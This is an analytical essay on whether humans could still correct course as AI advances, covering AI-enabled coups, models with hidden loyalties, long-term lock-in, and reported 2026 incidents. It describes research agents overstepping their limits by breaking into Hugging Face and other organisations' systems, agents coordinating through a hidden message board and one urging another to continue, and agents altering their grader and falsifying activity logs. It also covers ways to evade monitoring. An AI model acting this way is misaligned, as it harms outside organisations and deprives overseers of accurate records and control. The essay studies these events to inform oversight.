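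The two sides differ most over whether people at the top would keep real power. Kulveit gave the example of the British monarch, who has no say over the taxes officials still collect in his name. Other readers objected that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. The example supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not the claim that the power would be lost without conflict.

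Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state as an institution, its human leaders might do little more than sign what the systems produced. If they served one person, such as an American president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to fight that.

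## A small group seizing power with AI

A president whose AI systems obeyed only him could still switch them off, halt AI research or take AI out of hospitals, but nobody else could make him do it. Most people would have passed a political point of no return, although the president would not have.

*AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

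### The people a coup needs

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take over the government. The KGB's Alpha commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to depend less on the cooperation of people like these commandos as AI spreads. *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay from OpenAI's Strategic Futures team that gives only its writer's views, makes the same argument about autonomous weapons and income from data centres.

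Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help plotters seize power without needing other people's consent. The most direct is to replace soldiers and officials with AI, which obeys whoever its developers and operators have set it up to obey. If the law requires only that military AI follow the chain of command, the person at the top may get a force that never refuses orders. He would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

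An example with invented numbers shows how much protection refusal gives. Suppose a plot needs 20 units to obey, a single refusal stops it, and each human unit independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The plot then has a 12% chance of success (0.9²⁰). The chance rises to 35% if AI replaces ten of the units and 59% if it replaces 15. If AI replaces all 20, no refusal is possible. Real units do not decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others, and nervous commanders may all wait to see who is winning.

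Plotters who have no authority over the army could instead use AI systems with hidden loyalties. Someone at an AI company, perhaps its chief executive, might build systems that work normally for customers but secretly serve that person. The armed forces could buy and test such a system without noticing anything wrong until the day of the coup. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the first experimental test of this idea, found that auditors who could examine models only from the outside detected few hidden loyalties, whereas checks of the training data worked reliably. Those checks would help only if someone outside the plot could see the data.

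The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest models. A dozen people with a model that nobody else has could run millions of copies to design weapons, plan a political campaign or search a constitution for weaknesses. Laboratories already use their models internally before releasing them. If AI takes over much of AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until courts and regulators, working with older models, no longer understand what the group in the lead can do.

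In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. In this forecast, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

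These figures come from gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reasoning behind them is more useful, though rather uncomfortable. It relies on governments to stop companies from seizing power, even though it treats heads of government as the larger danger.

### From a defence contract to permanent rule

One path in *AI-enabled Coups* starts with a head of state who puts AI systems loyal to him into the army and the government. With some invented details, it might go like this:

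1. A president asks the legislature to pay for AI-run military units and an AI civil service, because a rival country is building both. The legislature agrees. The contracts make the systems answer to the president's office.
2. Over several years, AI takes over the jobs of officials who might have leaked documents or refused unlawful orders. The president's staff get the strongest models before anyone else, and use them to find legal loopholes and identify opponents early.
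3. The president loses an election and declares an emergency. The highest court rules against him. AI-run units occupy the parliament and the television stations, and block the roads from the main army bases.
4. AI systems police the country and watch for resistance. The government lives on income from data centres, and its engineers give each new generation of AI the same loyalty.

The groups that could have stopped him run out of options at different steps:

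| Group | Last effective means of correction | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Refuse the money, or make the systems refuse unlawful orders | Step 1, or during step 2 as loyal officials disappear |
| Courts | Order officials to disobey the president | Step 2 |
| Voters | Elect somebody else, then strike or protest | Step 3 |
| Army | Refuse to take part, or defend the parliament | Step 3 |
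| Rival states | Sanctions, sabotage or war | Step 4, if at all |

The legislature and the courts lose their influence before anybody sees a coup. Judges can still hold hearings in step 3, but no one is left to carry out their rulings. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for procedures that keep the form of accountability without meaningful enforcement. It studies six AI systems already in use in democracies and authoritarian states. These systems were for mass surveillance, predictive policing or the manipulation of information, and they included Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*).

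According to Sania and colleagues, AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, makes them cheaper and makes it harder to see who is responsible, but it does not create them. Their study is evidence that some of the conditions in step 2 exist today. It doesn't show how often those conditions lead any further, because the researchers selected systems that already caused concern.

Voters might lose their influence earlier than the table suggests if AI can shape what they believe. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) reports a warning in the journal *Science* that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that pass for local people and fake public agreement. If the president won his election this way, he would not need the emergency. AI swarms on that scale remain theoretical, but faked videos and invented news outlets have influenced recent election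 debates in several countries.

AI can also help people resist a seizure of power. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) agrees that AI has become an important tool of repression, but argues that it also helps citizens organise and resist, and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. This could matter a great deal in the first two steps. A journalist who uses AI to read 10,000 pages of contracts might discover whose orders the new military systems follow while the legislature can still change it. By step 4, everyone may know what the president has done but be unable to act on it.

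The military looks like the hardest group to replace with AI. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that the American military will hand over control to AI any time soon. It has more than two million troops on hundreds of bases, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. It is also slow to change. Some army units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it.

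He argues against the idea that a rogue AI could overthrow a government by force, and his argument is weaker against a human coup. A president can order new equipment through the normal budget instead of hacking into the army's existing equipment. He also needs only a few reliable units near the capital, not a modernised force on 750 foreign bases. But the human units would still have their tanks and helicopters in step 3, and the AI-run units would have to keep them out of the fight. Slow replacement therefore gives the legislature time, probably years, but doesn't guarantee that the army could stop a coup at the end of it.

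### Making the regime last

Citizens can recover from a coup. Argentina's generals seized power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983, and voters then got back most of what they had lost. A regime that controlled the most advanced AI might do permanent damage in seven years, for example by releasing a dangerous model or building a superintelligence without adequate checks. The regime might also last much longer.

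*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues chosen goals for millions of years. The paper defines lock-in as the moment when a notably uncertain feature of the long-term future becomes much more predictable. Certain people could still be able to change a locked-in institution that is stable against everything else. In such a regime, for example, the ruler could change course but the citizens could not.

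Their argument has three parts. The institution has to remember its goals, keep pursuing them, and survive attempts to stop it.

Remembering what its founders wanted is the easiest task for the institution. Computers can store exact copies of information in many places and correct errors by comparing them. The institution could also store an AI that understood its founders' wishes in detail, then restart it centuries later to ask what they would have wanted in a new situation. A written constitution can't be questioned this way, so each generation of judges has to interpret it again.

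Loyalty over long periods is less certain, because AI systems have to keep learning, and their goals might change as they do. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise them, or have several copies vote on important decisions. For example, if five copies each had an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more had drifted would be about 0.12%. Voting helps much less if a new fact or argument changes all the copies in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could stop its systems from encountering such ideas, and even halt research in philosophy and technology.

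All of this assumes that people can make AI reliably loyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be possible with enough time and effort, particularly for an institution so dominant that it can use slow and expensive checks. A president in the middle of a coup would lack both the time and that dominance. He would have to trust his systems after dismissing many of the people who could have checked them. If the systems turned out to have goals of their own, he would lose the ability to correct course along with everyone else.

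The institution would need to watch its opponents to survive them. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, on one rough estimate. At that price, a full-time AI observer would have cost $87,600 a year. Providing one for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a 300-fold fall, the same surveillance would cost $2.3 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, since it would mainly need to stop people from acquiring powerful weapons or escaping its reach.

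*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in is feasible but says little about how likely it is. Its estimate of millions of years applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up, which is far more than one president could achieve by occupying a parliament. An earlier version of the argument relied partly on Riedel's informal notes, and the blogger who made it called that part "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody can test its predictions about institutions run by machines that do not exist yet.

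### Why earlier regimes fell

Every past empire whose rulers hoped it would last forever has ended or changed, which seems to support the sceptics. How reassuring this is depends on why those empires ended or changed, and especially on whether the same causes would still operate if AI did the work of human subordinates.

Coups and revolutions depend most directly on subordinates. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or security forces turned against them, or stood aside while others did. Replacing these forces with loyal AI would remove that possibility. Citizens might still rebel, but they would have to defeat a force that never deserts, and a ruler with automated factories could keep enlarging it.

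When a dictator dies, the successor may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, considers such successions by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, apparently because most lose power for other reasons first. Longer lives would therefore do little to keep rulers in power unless their subordinates were also more loyal. If an AI kept following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, the regime would no longer depend on the ruler's survival or on subordinates' loyalty.

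A living ruler can also have second thoughts, with or without pressure from subordinates. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. If two dozen people shared control, they might also quarrel over those goals. Course-correction could still happen, then, but only the few in power could choose it, and everyone else could do nothing to bring it about.

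Foreign rivals are the strongest reason to doubt that a national coup would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and its enemies did not need German officers to change sides. A country with nuclear weapons could still threaten a regime whose soldiers were all machines. Rivals can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. But that influence works through human subordinates and would not affect AI officials.

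Rivals would stop protecting anyone if one regime came to dominate all the others, or if several similar regimes agreed to leave each other alone. An autocracy overtaking the democracies, one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, is therefore more worrying than its first step suggests.

### What people could still take back

The occupation of the parliament happens on a known date, but most of the chance to correct course is lost before then. In the calculation with 20 military units, the plot's chance of success rises from 12% to 59% while the only visible events are deliveries from defence companies. The same deliveries would take place in a country whose president never planned a coup. Such a president might even acquire the capability honestly and leave it to a less scrupulous successor.

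The legislature can easily reverse some of these preparations while it still has influence. It can change the rules about whom military AI must obey, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that AI loyal to one person or group doesn't control them all. It can also end exclusive access by giving courts, opposition parties and outside experts the same models as the president. That restores the balance within weeks if nobody has used the advantage yet, but it can't undo an election that was won or a weapon that was built before access was shared.

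Replacing AI with people takes longer because the country must first recruit and train them. Lawmakers who wanted to be safe by the next election might have to start several years before it.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest to reverse because someone has to find them first. Investigators would then have to work out which later systems the compromised model had helped to build, since it could have passed the loyalty on to them. Engineers would then have to go back to a model from before the tampering, which they could do only if they had kept one and could prove when the tampering began.

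## The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of its research models and locked away their weights because agents running on one of them had broken into another company's servers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Over the next two months, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic paused some of its work too. These events come closer to a test of course correction than any scenario or laboratory game, though nobody designed them as one.

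*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge the pauses. It defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the decision. That person must also have something to lose by not acting. The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A company with a working off switch still lacks control if the engineer who notices the problem can't get anyone to use it. Three of the paper's four writers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedies they propose, but the four abilities are still a sensible checklist.

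### The attack on Hugging Face

The problems began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models trained this way sometimes learn to earn it by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet.

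OpenAI later gave agents running on one of these models a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, because it seemed a likely place to find the answers. One agent paused after reasoning that an outside company was not part of its assignment. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline.

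In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Staff investigate a security alert and advise that OpenAI need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
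| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |
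| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. |

The last chance to prevent the attack passed on 11 July at the latest, and OpenAI did not find out for another nine days. Before then it had at least three opportunities to act, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

An OpenAI team noticed the agents' behaviour about two weeks after the first message, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not realise that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it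 had already replaced two of them. If Hugging Face had kept poorer records, OpenAI might have taken even longer to understand the problem.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some agents also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They recommend that a separate monitoring system always keep the record of what an agent did.

The clearest missed opportunity to challenge a decision came on 27 June, when the people on call advised against stopping the test even though the staff who investigated the alert had already linked it to the test and to the agents' message board. OpenAI's test kept running unless somebody decided it had to stop, whereas any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

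Outsiders have had little chance to examine that decision. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). All three missed opportunities came before that week.

OpenAI was able to stop the agents. On 5 July it repaired the flaws it knew about, and on 7 July it restarted its tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new flaws. After the alert of 19 July it acted much more thoroughly, stopping every use of the model it knew of within six days. This came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it cut short a further break-in to OpenAI's own research systems.

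OpenAI and Hugging Face could reverse part of the damage. OpenAI had never released the model, so it did not have to track down copies around the world, as Meta did with LLaMA. Even so, it did not find the version it had missed until 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down. Both companies could rebuild machines and change passwords. But agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset, and no repair could rule out that someone else had seen it.

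Anthropic's detection was no better. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic already had the evidence but apparently did not recognise it until OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

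Meta reported a similar case in August. Britain's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem was not limited to one company.

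### The August pauses

OpenAI first responded to the attack by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then let each piece of work resume once it met stricter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that pause on 18 August and mentioned "great cost and delays" to research. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

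Meanwhile, OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities, defines a critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

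The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

This went much better than July. OpenAI detected the ability before release, stopped the relevant work, and had nothing to reverse because no customer had the model yet. The main weakness was that the decision was hard to challenge. OpenAI wrote the framework, judged the evidence and decided when the safeguards were good enough, so anyone who disagreed would have had to persuade the company that wanted to release the model.

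OpenAI did publish some evidence. It built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a nearly impossible task would try to break into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a trap as a test may behave better there than in ordinary work. OpenAI also says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Another model from the same family, with different later training, took part in the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

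Under the new monitoring rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company running agents on 100,000 chips would need about 20,000 more to monitor them, and a competitor that didn't monitor its agents could use those chips for research.

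Anthropic initially took a different approach, saying on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

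The two companies' responses then became more alike. Both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, and Anthropic built an alert system similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals can evidently arrive at similar responses without a treaty when they have the same kind of accident. But each company chose for itself what to pause and for how long, and neither waited for the other before restarting.

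### The run that did not stop

The new system faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on live internet access and reached a public chatbot. The agent's task was to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from the task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the details from OpenAI's report.

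The harm was trivial, but the response is more interesting because OpenAI had been strengthening its controls for two months. This time the monitoring worked, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, although the August rule allowed only half an hour to rule out a false alarm.

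Two and a half hours is a great improvement on the eight weeks OpenAI needed in the summer. Whether it is fast enough depends on how fast the agents think. The fictional Agent-4 in *AI 2027* thinks 50 times as fast as a person, so in two and a half hours each copy could do as much thinking as a person does in 125 hours, or about three working weeks.

OpenAI permanently stopped training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Shortly before, it had emerged that OpenAI agents collecting data from American government websites had exceeded their tasks and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes the pause as the company's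 second in three months.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. The company fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, a claim that does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

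On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI relied on this monitoring to detect the next incident, and it resumed training before any outsider had confirmed that the gap was closed.

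By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had found these cases in a broad review that it began after the July attack. Most of the organisations presumably did not know at the time that an OpenAI agent was involved, so they could not have objected.

### How much the pauses prove

On a hopeful reading, the pauses show that leading AI companies can still stop. OpenAI gave up weeks of training on valuable models while it was preparing to sell shares, though no law required it to. It has promised to slow or stop developing any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and cites the August pause as an example. OpenAI also stopped using a new model internally after the model worked around a security check. Once the company understood a problem, it could stop the systems involved, so it had not passed a technical point of no return for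 them.

The pauses were easy, however. They lasted two weeks in August and 11 days in September, a small part of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated. Such short pauses are poor evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing first place.

The pauses mostly affected training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's products stayed available, so no hospital or employer had to manage without AI. The pauses therefore did not show whether a government could order a widely used model out of service despite the economic disruption. They also did not test whether published models could be recalled, because the model responsible for most of the July attack had never left OpenAI.

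How easily the agents could be stopped also depended heavily on their goals. By OpenAI's account, they were mainly trying to get test answers. A system that was trying to survive, or to copy itself to other computers, would be much harder to switch off. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up, reached a similar conclusion in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the panel's conclusion as being that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

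Finally, one company's pause doesn't bind anyone else. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A similar group of agents could then run on the computers of someone with weaker monitoring, or none, and OpenAI would be unable to shut them down.

### Stopping somebody else's laboratory

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work.

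The competitors agreed to a striking extent, but none of them agreed to let anyone else stop them. Amodei thought the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has said who outside the company can stop anything.

Anthropic had pointed to bank supervision as a model for its evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three things the evaluators lack. The bank can't cut off the supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance. As a last step, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator who has only a desk in the building and permission to publish can tell the public about a dangerous decision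 but can't prevent it.

One proposal is a contract under which an outside supervisor could halt three kinds of action: training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed environment. A company that accepted this alone could fall behind, so the power to halt would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed. The proposal cites a precedent from American banking. Before there was a national central bank, New York's banks supervised each other through a clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel any that failed.

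The paper describes two weaknesses. A laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, so lasting supervision would need a law. Supervisors may also fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never took the strongest step available, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

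The events of 27 June suggest that the power to stop OpenAI's agents would not have been enough on its own. A supervisor with that power could have prevented the attack two weeks later, but only by understanding the alert better than the on-call staff did. OpenAI's own leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board on 5 July. An outside supervisor would also have needed someone to pass on what the team saw in May.

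Others in the industry opposed slowing down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was among those who argued that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators ask the right questions, much as auditors examine their accounts. Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. The September incident gives his argument some support, because a better-engineered automatic stop would have ended the run sooner. But a company that keeps training at full speed has less time for that engineering before the next model arrives.

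On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic already had a similar rule. These rules cover how a model behaves, but somebody still has to decide when to shut it down.

That decision gets harder as companies commit more money. One estimate cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues puts Anthropic's computing deals in the 11 months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion, and many of them run for years. A company with such contracts can absorb an 11-day pause in training, but during a pause of several years it would be paying for computing power it had expected to use on new models.

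Governments could overrule the companies, but in September the American government showed little interest in doing so. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development the day after Amodei's essay appeared, although he acknowledged that some regulation was necessary. It also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that people must keep AI from evading human control. Xi's concern could be an opening for a verified international regime, but his speech did not commit any country to inspections.

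Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Lieu, a Democrat from California, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The September run is a good argument for adding regular drills to such a law, since OpenAI already had an automatic stop but didn't learn that it did not work until it was needed. Requiring companies to have a switch is also different from requiring them to use it in particular circumstances. In June and July, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents, but the people responsible did not see why they should.

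### Estimates of the time left

On 12 September, Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, agents acting as a swarm might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, The Korea Times reports. That would be between March and September 2027.

The warning is most useful for judging which measures could be ready in time. If Amodei is right, governments can't rely on anything that takes years to prepare, such as a register of the world's AI chips or an international plan for isolating networks. A company could still rehearse its shutdown procedures in the time left, and the laboratories could probably sign a contract with an outside supervisor if they wanted one. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to slow down too, which makes the warning more credible, though a slowdown by everyone would also protect it from being overtaken.

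Other insiders estimated the risk of human extinction, but not when the last chance to prevent it would pass. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, stayed but put it above 10% for the same period. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

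These are the judgements of a few people, and other experts disagree. The Korea Times found no consensus on when AI might cause a catastrophe or how likely one is. Bengio and colleagues called the risk "unusually ambiguous" in February, before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone.

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, but he set no date, so the lack of a takeover by any given year could not prove him wrong. Amodei's forecast is more specific, but it will still be hard to score, because if agents have not taken over the internet by September 2027, he can credit the safeguards while his critics can say there was never any danger.
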